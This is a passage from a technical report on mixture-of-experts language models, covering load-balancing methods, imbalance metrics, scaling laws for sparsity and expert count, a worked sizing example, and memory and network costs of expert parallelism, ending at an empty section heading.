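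Nguyen and colleagues' own method balances the experts on only 0.1 to 1 per cent of training steps. On those steps, it rescales the rows and columns of the table of scores until every token has the same total weight and every expert has the same total load. On the other steps, the model uses ordinary top-k routing. One version reached a perplexity of 34.57 in the first setting and 33.31 in the second, better than either alternative in both, and added less than half a per cent to training time. The method stops balancing once training ends, because a single text is not a fair sample of all text and forcing it to use every expert equally would override the router's scores.

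The same problem can arise during training, depending on which tokens the auxiliary loss averages over. Suppose a batch contains a file of code and a poem of the same length. Experts A and B each process half of the code, experts C and D each process half of the poem, and the probabilities match the loads. Over the whole batch, every load is 0.25, so the penalty before multiplying by α is 1, its value for even use. Over the code alone, the loads are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the penalty is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The poem alone also gives 2. A penalty calculated separately for each document would therefore push the router to send some of the code to C and D, even though the layer is balanced over the batch and each pair of experts has a specialty.

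This problem can arise by accident in large training runs, which split each batch across many processors. Each processor may hold only a few texts at a time, so if the software calculates the penalty on each processor and averages the results, the effect is close to requiring balance within every text. The processors can avoid this by adding up their counts before calculating the penalty. This takes little communication because each layer has only one count per expert.

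### Adding a bias to the scores

DeepSeek's alternative, which it calls auxiliary-loss-free balancing, leaves the router's gradient alone. Each expert has a bias b_i, a number that starts at zero. The router selects the experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where s_i is the score after the sigmoid or whichever function the model uses. It then calculates the output weights from s_i without the bias. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the update that follows each training step:

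$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{E} - f_i\right)$$

An expert's bias goes down by u if the expert has more than its fair share, 1/E, and up by u if it has less.

Suppose two experts compete for the last place in a token's top k, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. The first is overloaded and the second underused, and u is 0.001. The gap closes by 0.002 per step, so after 10 steps both experts are at 0.610. After 11 steps the first is at 0.609 and the second at 0.611, so the token goes to the second expert. That expert's output weight is still based on its original score of 0.60.

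A bias shifts an expert's score by the same amount for every token, so the first tokens to switch experts are those for which two experts had nearly equal scores. This should do little harm, although those tokens go to an expert that the router scored lower.

*DeepSeek-V4* sets u to 0.001 for both the Pro and Flash models. It also keeps an auxiliary loss, calculated on each sequence of text, to prevent extreme imbalance within that sequence. Balance within a sequence is the strictest kind to require, as in the example of the code and the poem, and DeepSeek gives this loss a weight of only 0.0001, a hundredth of the α in Omi and colleagues' baseline.

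The fixed step is the weak point because, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a small step makes the biases slow to adapt and a large one makes the loads oscillate. Slow adaptation is less of a problem in a long training run. In the earlier four-expert example, the square root of softplus put A ahead of B by 0.31. Biases that each moved 0.001 per training step in opposite directions would close that gap in about 155 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which takes at least roughly 350,000 steps. The delay matters most at the start of training, when collapse sets in.

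### Trinity's smaller steps near balance

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the routers were unstable in their first attempts to train Arcee AI's Trinity Large. They suspected the fixed step size of the bias updates. A bias that always moves by the full step can never settle on its ideal value, so it keeps overshooting and reversing. The combined size of these movements also grows with the number of experts.

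Their replacement, soft-clamped momentum expert bias updates, makes the step depend on the size of the imbalance. It first expresses each expert's shortfall as a fraction of the average load:

$$v_i = \frac{\bar{n} - n_i}{\bar{n}}$$

Here n_i is the number of tokens that expert i received and n̄ is the average over all experts. The step is then λ tanh(κv_i), with λ = 0.0005 and κ = 2. The function tanh is nearly proportional to its input near zero but never goes beyond -1 or 1, so small imbalances produce small steps and large ones can't produce huge steps. For a layer with four experts, where a fair load is 0.25, the steps are:

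| Expert's load | v | DeepSeek-V4's fixed step | Trinity Large's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | -1.80 | -0.001 | -0.00050 |
| 0.30 | -0.20 | -0.001 | -0.00019 |
| 0.26 | -0.04 | -0.001 | -0.00004 |
| 0.10 | +0.60 | +0.001 | +0.00042 |

The method then subtracts the average step from each expert's step, so that the biases don't drift up or down together. Next, it gives equal weight to the new step and the running average of earlier ones, so random errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Sirovatka and colleagues found that removing the tanh limit balanced the experts faster at first but made training unstable later.

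Trinity Large finished training without a loss spike, but this is weak evidence for the new update because the team changed several things at once to stabilise the run. The smaller Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini also trained without a spike, using the fixed step with only the centring added. They selected eight of 128 experts per layer, whereas Trinity Large selects four of 256, so the fixed step may become a problem only in sparser models.

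### Calculating the bias directly

Moonshot AI did away with the step altogether in Kimi K3, which has 896 experts per layer, 3.5 times as many as Trinity Large. Its method, quantile balancing, calculates the biases from the distribution of the scores. *MoE World Tour* (Su, 2026) treats the task as an allocation problem in which every expert must receive the same number of tokens.

The simplest case has two experts, A and B, with one selected per token. Suppose that over four tokens A's scores minus B's are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and -0.05. A gets three tokens and B gets one. Lowering A's bias by 0.15 changes the differences to 0.15, 0.05, -0.05 and -0.20, so each expert gets two. The 0.15 is the median of the original differences, so the software can find it by sorting them. If each step instead lowered A's bias by 0.001 and raised B's by the same amount, the third token would take 51 steps to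 switch.

The median is the right quantile here because each expert should get half the tokens. With more experts, each one's fair share is smaller, and the quantile changes with it. An expert's lead is then the distance between its score and the cut-off for that token's top k. This is harder to calculate because the cut-off also depends on the other experts' biases.

A later part of *MoE World Tour* shows that the difficulty disappears if the number of experts per token can vary. With m tokens, n experts and an average of k experts per token, each expert's cut-off is its (mk/n + 1)th highest score. For 1,000 tokens, four experts and an average of one expert per token, that is the 251st highest score, so exactly 250 tokens score above it if there are no ties. This load-balancing derivation gives essentially the same threshold as expert threshold routing.

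When a batch is spread over many processors, an existing shortcut calculates a quantile on each processor and averages the results. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that this generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose one processor has leads of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3, and another has 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their medians, 0.1 and 0.8, average 0.45, and only two of the six leads are above that. The median of all six is 0.25, with three above it. The error depends on how the batch is divided.

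Even an exact calculation balances expert use only for the batch it uses, and part of any batch's imbalance is due to chance. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* instead uses a running average to target the expected balance over all the training data, and reports better results than both the auxiliary loss and the fixed-step bias.

Public evidence for quantile balancing is encouraging but limited. Kimi's announcement credits the method with removing a sensitive setting but doesn't compare it with other methods. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions a proof that it can in theory balance the experts perfectly, but balancing the experts doesn't necessarily make the model better. Outside Moonshot, *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that Open Athena, which trains large MoE models, validated the method on a model with 32 billion total and 5 billion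 active parameters, trained on 326 billion tokens.

### Balancing through the shape of the router

Omi and colleagues object to the goal of even use itself. If the router keeps moving similar tokens between experts to even out the loads, several experts learn the same things. Their similarity-preserving loss, SimBal, ignores the loads and constrains the router's matrix R, which in their notation has one column per expert:

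$$L = \lVert R^{\top} R - I \rVert_1$$

I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss is zero when every column has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Then no expert can receive tokens just because its column is longer, and no two experts' columns can match the same feature. According to Omi and colleagues, similar tokens then keep going to similar experts throughout training.

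Experiments compared SimBal with the auxiliary loss at two model sizes. The larger model had 3.14 billion total and 761 million active parameters. After 78.6 billion tokens, its perplexity was 8.30 with SimBal and 8.52 with the auxiliary loss, a difference of 0.025 in loss. SimBal reached the auxiliary loss's final result after about 50 billion tokens, hence the reported 36 per cent faster convergence. The percentage is large compared with the difference in loss because loss falls slowly late in training, when even a small improvement takes many tokens.

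The experts were also less redundant with SimBal. To measure this, Omi and colleagues ran all the experts on the same tokens and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of outputs. The lowest value was 0.003 with SimBal and 0.024 with the auxiliary loss. This check needs 3.6 to 4.9 times the normal computation, but a sample of 4 million tokens was enough.

It is less clear whether SimBal keeps the loads even. The reported measures count how many experts were active at all, over the whole validation set or within a sequence, so an expert that processed one token would count as much as one that processed a million. The loss can't guarantee even loads either, since many tokens may have vectors that point in similar directions. The comparison also leaves out bias-based balancing, which a developer today would probably use instead.

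### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

All these methods leave some imbalance in any given batch. Some training software handles the remainder by giving each expert a fixed number of places, called its capacity:

$$\text{capacity} = c \cdot \frac{Nk}{E}$$

N is the number of tokens in the batch, and c is the capacity factor, which gives each expert some room above its fair share. Fixed sizes let the software reserve memory in advance and run the same operations on every step. When an expert is full, the software drops any further tokens assigned to it.

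With 1,000 tokens, four experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of c = 1.25, each expert has 312 places. If the experts' shares of the tokens are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first expert receives 700 tokens and drops 388 of them, while the other three leave 636 places empty, about half the total. The capacity limit shortens the wait for the busiest processor, but in this example 39 per cent of the tokens are not processed by any expert.

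When an expert drops a token, the token's vector continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution, and any shared expert still processes it. With top-8 routing, a token that loses one assignment usually keeps the other seven, so a drop rate for assignments, such as the 3.4 per cent in Open Athena's largest run, is not the share of tokens that the layer skipped. Dropping also makes a token's result depend on the rest of its batch, which can affect test scores. The alternative is to set no limit on how many tokens each expert accepts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* describes such a layer, where every token reaches all k of its experts, but the software must then handle uneven amounts of work.

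### Measuring imbalance during a run

The standard measurement is the maximum violation, or MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's load relative to the average:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i f_i - 1/E}{1/E}$$

This measure is 0 when all experts are used equally. In the four-expert example it is (0.7 - 0.25) / 0.25 = 1.8, so the busiest expert has 180 per cent more work than an even share. Loads are worth recording both over the whole batch, to show whether training is reaching all the experts, and over each processor's portion of it, to show how long processors will wait for one another.

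MaxVio is poor at detecting experts that receive few or no tokens. If one of 256 experts receives none and the others share the tokens evenly, MaxVio is only 0.004. Developers therefore also need to record the lowest load or the number of experts below some minimum.

The auxiliary loss is a poor substitute for either. Suppose one expert receives 70 per cent of tokens with a probability of 0.26 on each, barely ahead of the other three. On the remaining tokens its probability is zero, and the other three experts share those tokens equally. The loads are again 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but the penalty before multiplying by α is 0.84, lower than the 1 that even use would give.

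Each layer needs to be measured separately. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* reports that experts in that layer are harder to keep evenly used with Muon, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that trained both DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity. In models with about 50 billion parameters, Li, Jin and colleagues found that z-loss, a common penalty on large router scores, damaged the last layer but helped the first ones. An average over all layers could hide both effects.

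Li and colleagues also describe a collapse that doesn't show up in token counts. Suppose each token goes to two experts, one of A and B and one of C and D, and all four receive the same number of tokens, so MaxVio is 0. If whichever of A and B is chosen always gets 95 per cent of the output weight, C and D contribute almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore apply the MaxVio formula to each expert's share of the output weight. Here A and B have shares of 0.475 each, and the result is 0.9.

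Experts can fail even when these routing figures look normal. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, of which eight ran for each token. In the lower layers, the experts' norms, a measure of the size of their parameters, shrank steadily while the training loss, validation loss and load-balance figures all looked normal. When the researchers switched off every routed expert in those layers, the model's quality barely changed. A developer can run the same test on a saved copy of the model during training, and can track the norms with almost no extra computation.

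## Choosing the total size, the active size and the number of experts

Load balancing keeps every expert in use, but a developer still has to decide how many experts to have and how big to make them. The main limit is training compute, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, an active parameter takes about 2 FLOP to run and about 4 more to train, so

$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

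Here C is the training compute, N_a the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula does not include the total number of parameters, so by this count extra experts add no training compute. The question is how much they improve the model and when they stop improving it.

### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measure the benefit as efficiency leverage (EL), which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss:

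$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

A leverage of 2 means that the sparse model gets there with half the compute. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and fitted a law with three inputs. The first is the activation ratio A, the share of a layer's experts that process a token, counting shared experts. The second is granularity G, which they define as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that gives 2 × 7,168 / 3,072 = 4.7. The third is the compute budget C. The law is

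$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \gamma(\log G)^2 + \beta\log G}$$

with a = 1.23, d = -0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = -0.117. Â is very nearly A + 0.0163. It is below 1 for any sparse model of interest and the exponent is negative, so leverage rises as the activation ratio falls.

Tian and colleagues predict a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP with an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent and a granularity of 12. They don't give the bases of the logarithms alongside the formula, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce the prediction. The budget contributes 1.23 - 0.0761 × 22 = -0.444 to the exponent. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.585, so granularity contributes 0.215 - 0.419, which is -0.205 when calculated from the unrounded terms. The exponent is therefore -0.649, and raising 0.0473 to that power gives 7.2.

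Because of the constant 0.0163, leverage at this budget and granularity cannot exceed about 14, however sparse the model is. Halving the activation ratio from 1/32 to 1/64 raises it from 7.2 to 9.4. Leverage also depends on the budget, and at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP the same architecture has a leverage of only 5.1.

That smaller budget is also the largest used in the experiments behind the law, so the 10²² figure extrapolates by a factor of 33 in compute. The researchers fitted the law to results with a leverage below 6 and held out those with higher leverage to test it, and it passed. They varied one design choice at a time and assumed that the effects were largely independent, so the law could miss interactions between design choices.

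A larger test compared Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0.

The claim that this confirms a leverage of over 7 is based on the ratio of active parameters, 6.11 / 0.85 = 7.2. That ratio leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes it. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, the length both models support, the dense model needs about 42 billion FLOP per token and Ling-mini-beta about 7.1 billion, a ratio of about 6. A leverage of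 6 is still a large saving, but it comes from a single pair of models.

For the same training compute, a sparse model should also use less compute per token than a dense one and train on more tokens. At 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues estimate that the best dense model uses 56 billion FLOP per token and trains on 180 billion tokens, while the best sparse model uses 31 billion FLOP per token and trains on 323 billion tokens. They think this difference explains why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of sparse models fades with scale. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, which probably left the sparse ones undertrained.

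### The case for smaller experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues for small experts. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives many unrelated kinds of tokens and has to store knowledge that is hard to use all at once. The paper proposes splitting each expert into several narrower ones and selecting proportionally more of them.

A layer with 16 experts that selects 2 for each token has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, each with a quarter of the original intermediate width, and the layer selects 8 of the resulting 64, there are 4,426,165,368 possible sets. The number of expert parameters and the expert arithmetic per token stay the same. Each expert can specialise more narrowly, and the layer can combine several experts when a token requires several kinds of knowledge.

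The number of possible sets of experts measures flexibility, and a router might never learn to use most of them. Trained models are better evidence of quality. A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters performed about as well as a model of the older GShard design with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. A 16-billion-parameter version matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, while using about 40 per cent of the computation. That is a leverage of roughly 2.5, if benchmark scores are used in place of loss. These comparisons test the combined effect of small experts and shared experts.

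### The case for shared experts

Splitting the experts still lets several of them learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so Dai and colleagues added shared experts.

To keep the computation constant, each shared expert replaces one selected expert. With one shared expert, the router in the example chooses 7 of the other 63. This divides the number of possible sets by eight, to 553,270,671, which is still 4.6 million times the original 120.

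The measured benefit of shared experts is small. Tian and colleagues varied the shared fraction of the active experts from zero to 83 per cent and usually found the lowest loss at a low but non-zero value. For budgets above 10²⁰ FLOP the best fraction was one in twelve, and they recommend a single shared expert for large models. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, also found that models with shared experts did better. Their best fraction was between 13 and 31 per cent, and nearby fractions gave similar losses.

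Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, left out shared experts. They cite earlier work that found mixed or negative results, and their own preliminary tests showed no meaningful difference at equal compute. Qwen3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro also have none. One shared expert is a reasonable default, but leaving it out probably does little harm.

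### Where more and smaller experts stop helping

At 10²² FLOP and an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent, Tian and colleagues' law gives a leverage of 5.3 for a granularity of 2, 6.5 for 4, and 7.2 for 8 to 16. In the experiments, loss fell as the experts got smaller, until a granularity of around 12, and then rose. The best granularity was roughly the same at every compute budget. When the router balanced its load poorly, the best expert size was larger, so a developer who can't keep the experts evenly used has less to gain from making them smaller.

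Ludziejewski and colleagues published an earlier law in 2024, in which finer experts always reduce the loss. Part of the disagreement comes from their definition of granularity, which gives twice the value for the same expert. Their 16 is therefore 8 in Tian and colleagues' units, the point where Tian and colleagues' curve flattens. Ludziejewski and colleagues also used the same training settings for every run, whereas Tian and colleagues retuned them for each budget.

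Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, trained 446 models and found that loss first fell and then rose as the number of active experts grew. They held the active size fixed, so more experts meant smaller ones. The best number was about 7, counting shared experts, whatever the size of the model. Ling-mini-beta has 13, DeepSeek-V4 has 7, MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 8, Amazon's Ergo has 9 and Kimi K3 has 18. Both laws are fairly flat near their minimum, so anything from about 7 to 13 looks defensible.

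The two laws seem to disagree much more about sparsity. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss from the lowest activation ratio they tried, 0.8 per cent, at every budget. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ideal active share of parameters falls from 43 per cent for a 20-billion-parameter model to 20 per cent for a trillion-parameter model. No model with a trillion or more parameters in this report's earlier table has an active share near 20 per cent.

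The results differ because the two studies held different quantities fixed. Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token constant and added experts, so sparser models were larger in total. Zhao and colleagues kept the total size constant and made the experts wider and fewer, so denser models used more computation, which the comparison did not count against them. Their range of 20 to 43 per cent therefore applies to a developer with limited memory and unlimited compute. Even that developer should not use a fully dense model, because the experts become too few and too large. When Zhao and colleagues took the cost of computation into account, their recommended range dropped to between 5 and 9 per cent, close to the 3 to 5 per cent of the largest current models.

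Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, cover both situations with one set of models. They extend the usual scaling law for dense models with two terms that depend on r, the fraction of experts that are active:

$$L = e + a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta} + c\, r^{-\lambda} + d\, r^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma}$$

L is the loss, N the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters, except r, are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the law for leverage. The terms in a and b shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last term combines r with N, so the best sparsity can depend on the model's total size.

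With no limit on N, the sparsest models had the lowest loss at every budget. The best total size rose with sparsity and the best active size fell, which left compute for more training tokens. With N fixed, the best sparsity was usually intermediate, and it was higher for larger models and lower for larger budgets. A small, very sparse model has too few active parameters to make good use of a large budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), which also considers hardware costs, found the same trends in its own runs at five budgets with no size limit.

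All this evidence comes from small models. Tian and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the formula at the start of this section gives about 10²⁵ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, some 30,000 times more. The direction of these trends is more likely to hold at that scale than the exact optimum. Across more than 670 models, Wan and colleagues found that the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widened as compute budgets grew, so a slightly wrong choice should raise a large model's loss less.

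### Whether total size buys knowledge and active size buys reasoning

The loss averages over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. A common view is that a model's stored knowledge depends on its total parameters, while its reasoning depends more on its active parameters and its training data. This is plausible because a few experts can store a fact about a minor river and run only when it is relevant, while working out the next step of a proof takes computation on the current tokens, which only the active parameters perform.

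*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) tested this on artificial tasks. Adding experts helped models memorise a phone book, but did not consistently help them find the shortest path between points in networks they had not seen in training. On the second task, the number of active parameters predicted performance better than the total number. The models always used two experts per token and had a fixed depth, so their active size depended only on their width.

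Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss but different sparsity on standard benchmarks. For world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, the loss predicted the score and sparsity made no difference. In reading comprehension, where the model has to work out the answer from a given text, sparser models did worse. The researchers suspect this is because sparser models use less computation per token, but they call for further analysis.

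Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active ones, all on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss kept falling, and so did the error on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance improved at first and then got worse, even though training loss still fell. Models trained mainly on code showed the same reversal on programming problems.

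The reversal depended on active size. Sparser models were better at everything when few parameters were active, but with more active parameters, the best models for mathematics and code were denser.

The researchers tried two common ways of improving reasoning. They sampled 128 answers to each problem and took the most frequent, and they separately trained the models further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each method raised scores, but the models with too many experts still fell behind. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse models gained more than dense ones from writing out their reasoning, but they compared models with similar active sizes and did not study how many experts a model should have.

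Every model in Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment was trained on the same amount of data, so adding experts also reduced the data per expert. The experiment therefore can't establish that sparsity alone harms reasoning. If the load is even, each expert is trained on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens when 2 of 8 experts are active, but only about 1 billion when 2 of 256 are active. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for this dataset means a model of about 6 billion total parameters. The researchers expect that with more data the best model for reasoning could be sparser.

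Active size also had a separate effect. Among models with the same number of training tokens per total parameter, those that used more experts per token did better on reasoning. But changing the learning rate and the starting values of some parameters produced a similar gap between knowledge and reasoning, so the gap is not unique to mixture-of-experts models.

Ling-mini-beta's results suggest that more data can make up for much of the effect of a smaller active size. The model was trained on 57 tokens per total parameter, well above 20. With about a seventh of the dense model's active parameters, it averaged 34.7 on mathematics, against 32.9 for the dense model, and 39.8 on code, against 36.9. It also scored higher on Multi-LogiEval, a test of logical reasoning, with 61.3 against 55.6. The exception was BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 35.7 and the dense model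 48.0. Most of these results would not be expected if reasoning depended strictly on active parameters.

Theory doesn't settle how to choose a model's total size, active size and number of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives a worst-case error bound that depends mainly on the number of active parameters, with an extra term that grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. The proof considers each pattern of routes separately, so it is little help in estimating how many facts a model can store across all its experts.

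The evidence for this view is strongest for knowledge, where every study that varied the number of experts supports it. For reasoning, the evidence supports the weaker claim that extra experts help only if there is enough data to train them, and that more active computation is better at a given amount of data per parameter.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The two DeepSeek-V4 models show how large the difference can be. The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-V4* for the base versions, which had no post-training, and for their predecessor. SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions, and FACTS Parametric also tests facts that the model has to recall without looking them up.

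| | V3.2-Base | V4-Flash-Base | V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671B | 284B | 1.6T |
| Active parameters | 37B | 13B | 49B |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| TriviaQA | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| BBH | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |

Pro beats Flash by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified and 29 on FACTS Parametric, but by less than 2 on BBH and GSM8K. The common view predicts this pattern, but the comparison doesn't test that view because Pro has both 5.6 times the total parameters and 3.8 times the active parameters.

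The contrast also partly depends on which benchmarks still have room for improvement. Both models score around 90 on GSM8K, so neither can lead by much. TriviaQA tests knowledge, but scores are already high and the gap is only 2.8 points. On the harder MATH benchmark and on HumanEval, Pro leads by about 7 points.

Even factual knowledge depends on more than total size. The older V3.2-Base has 2.4 times Flash's total parameters but scores lower on both tests of factual recall. DeepSeek attributes Flash's advantage over the older model to better data, architecture and training.

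After post-training, a model can write out long reasoning before it answers, which adds computation without adding parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash performs comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. It remains behind on the most difficult agent tasks and on knowledge, where more thinking can't recover a fact that the model never stored.

### A sizing decision at 10²² FLOP

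Suppose a developer has 10²² FLOP for pretraining and wants a general model that is also good at mathematics and code. The developer first divides the budget between model size and data. Tian and colleagues' fit gives 31 billion FLOP per token and 323 billion tokens, while Wan and colleagues' fit gives 40 billion FLOP per token and 250 billion tokens. If the developer allows 8 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6, to cover the extra arithmetic in attention, the two fits correspond to 3.9 and 5.0 billion active parameters. The developer starts with 4 billion, which leaves enough compute for about 310 billion tokens.

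Suppose 1 billion of the active parameters are outside the experts and 3 billion are in them. The activation ratio then determines the total size. A ratio of 1/32, for example, gives 96 billion parameters in the experts and 97 billion overall. The leverage figures below come from Tian and colleagues' law with a granularity of 12.

| Activation ratio of experts | Total parameters | Training tokens per total parameter | Predicted leverage |
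|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 16B | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1/8 | 25B | 13 | 3.6 |
| 1/16 | 49B | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 1/32 | 97B | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 1/64 | 193B | 1.6 | 9.4 |

The largest model that fits in memory would have the lowest loss, and it is probably the right choice if the model will mostly answer factual questions. But the 97-billion-parameter model would have only 3.2 training tokens per total parameter, far below the about 20 at which Nakamura and colleagues' models did best at mathematics. The 16-billion-parameter model would reach 20 but lose most of the leverage.

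Making the model smaller and training it for longer also reaches 20 tokens per parameter. With 1.6 billion active parameters, the same budget is enough for about 760 billion tokens. At an activation ratio of 1/32, the model has about 37 billion parameters in total, which gives roughly 21 tokens per parameter.

One design that fits has 32 layers, a width of 2,560 and an expert width of 512. Each expert has 3 × 2,560 × 512 = 3.93 million parameters. Each layer has 287 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router selects 8 of the routed experts, so 9 of the 288 run for each token. The experts contain 36.2 billion parameters in total, of which 1.13 billion are active, and attention adds about half a billion to both counts. The granularity is 10, which is within the flat part of the curve, and the number of active experts, 9, is between the two laws' optimal values.

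This is the better choice for the stated purpose, and Ling-mini-beta is a precedent on a slightly smaller budget. However, the model trains on more than five times the optimal number of tokens for its size under Tian and colleagues' fit, so its loss will be higher than a larger model could reach with the same compute. Its smaller active size may also hurt the reasoning that the extra data is meant to help. The developer also needs 760 billion tokens of good text. If only 310 billion are available, the 16- or 25-billion-parameter model in the table would be safer.

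The developer can check the decision in a pilot by training scaled-down versions of the 37- and 97-billion-parameter designs with 10²⁰ FLOP each, which together would use 2 per cent of the compute budget. The developer should compare them on factual and mathematical questions separately, because the overall loss will tend to favour the design with more experts. Models this small may get almost no mathematics problems right, so their loss on the text of the correct answers, which Nakamura and colleagues also measured, will be more informative than their scores.

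## Fitting the model to memory and networks

The compute formula used to size these models counts only active parameters, so its estimate doesn't rise when experts are added. On real hardware, though, extra experts place substantial demands on memory and networks. Some processor has to store each expert and read its weights from memory every time the expert runs, and the system has to send tokens to the processors that hold their experts.

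An MoE that Open Athena trained, with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, gives an idea of how much of the benefit this can take away. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the design should in theory have been 6.7 times as fast as Open Athena's dense recipe, but it was 3.6 times as fast on Google's TPU v4 chips.

### Moving weights or moving tokens

Training a model takes far more memory than storing the finished one. Wojdyla gives 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, a standard optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. Open Athena's later model, Marin 535B-A23B, has 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state is almost 8 TiB (8.56 trillion bytes). One of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors (GPUs) has 185 GiB available,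 so the state alone needs 44 of them. The state of a dense model with 23 billion parameters, which does roughly the same arithmetic per token, would need two.

The real figure for Marin was probably nearer 12 bytes per parameter. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists a variant of Muon as the main optimiser, and Muon normally keeps one running average where Adam keeps two.

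Ordinary data parallelism gives each GPU a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch, which is impossible at this size. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides the weights among the GPUs. Before computing a layer, each GPU collects that layer's weights from the others, and it discards them afterwards. Expert parallelism leaves each expert where it is and moves the tokens.

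Suppose a token is on GPU 1, and the router selects one expert on GPU 2 and one on GPU 4, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. GPU 1 sends a copy of the token's vector to both GPUs, a step called dispatch. GPUs 2 and 4 run their experts on this vector, together with vectors from other GPUs, and return the outputs. GPU 1 then multiplies the outputs by 0.73 and 0.27 and adds them, which is the combine step. Every GPU sends and receives at the same time, and the exchange happens again in the next layer.

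Wojdyla's example batch of 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens on 64 GPUs can be used to compare the traffic from moving tokens with that from moving weights. Each GPU has 65,536 tokens. Marin sends each token to 8 of 384 experts as a vector of 3,072 numbers at 2 bytes each, so a GPU sends at most 3.2 GB per layer and gets the same amount back. If about 97 per cent of the parameters are in the experts, as in a smaller design that Open Athena considered, each of the 48 layers has about 10.8 billion expert parameters. Under FSDP, every GPU would have to collect nearly all of these, about 21 GB. Moving tokens therefore takes less than a third as much traffic as moving weights. With more than about 220,000 tokens per GPU, moving weights would take less traffic.

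The distance data travels matters as much as the amount. Each GPU in one of Open Athena's racks can send 900 GB per second within the rack, but only 50 GB per second between racks. A rack has 64 usable GPUs with 11.6 TiB of memory in total, and the largest model the team could fit in one with FSDP alone had 360 billion parameters. Expert parallelism raised the limit to 535 billion, with the same number of active parameters.

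### How Open Athena's run went

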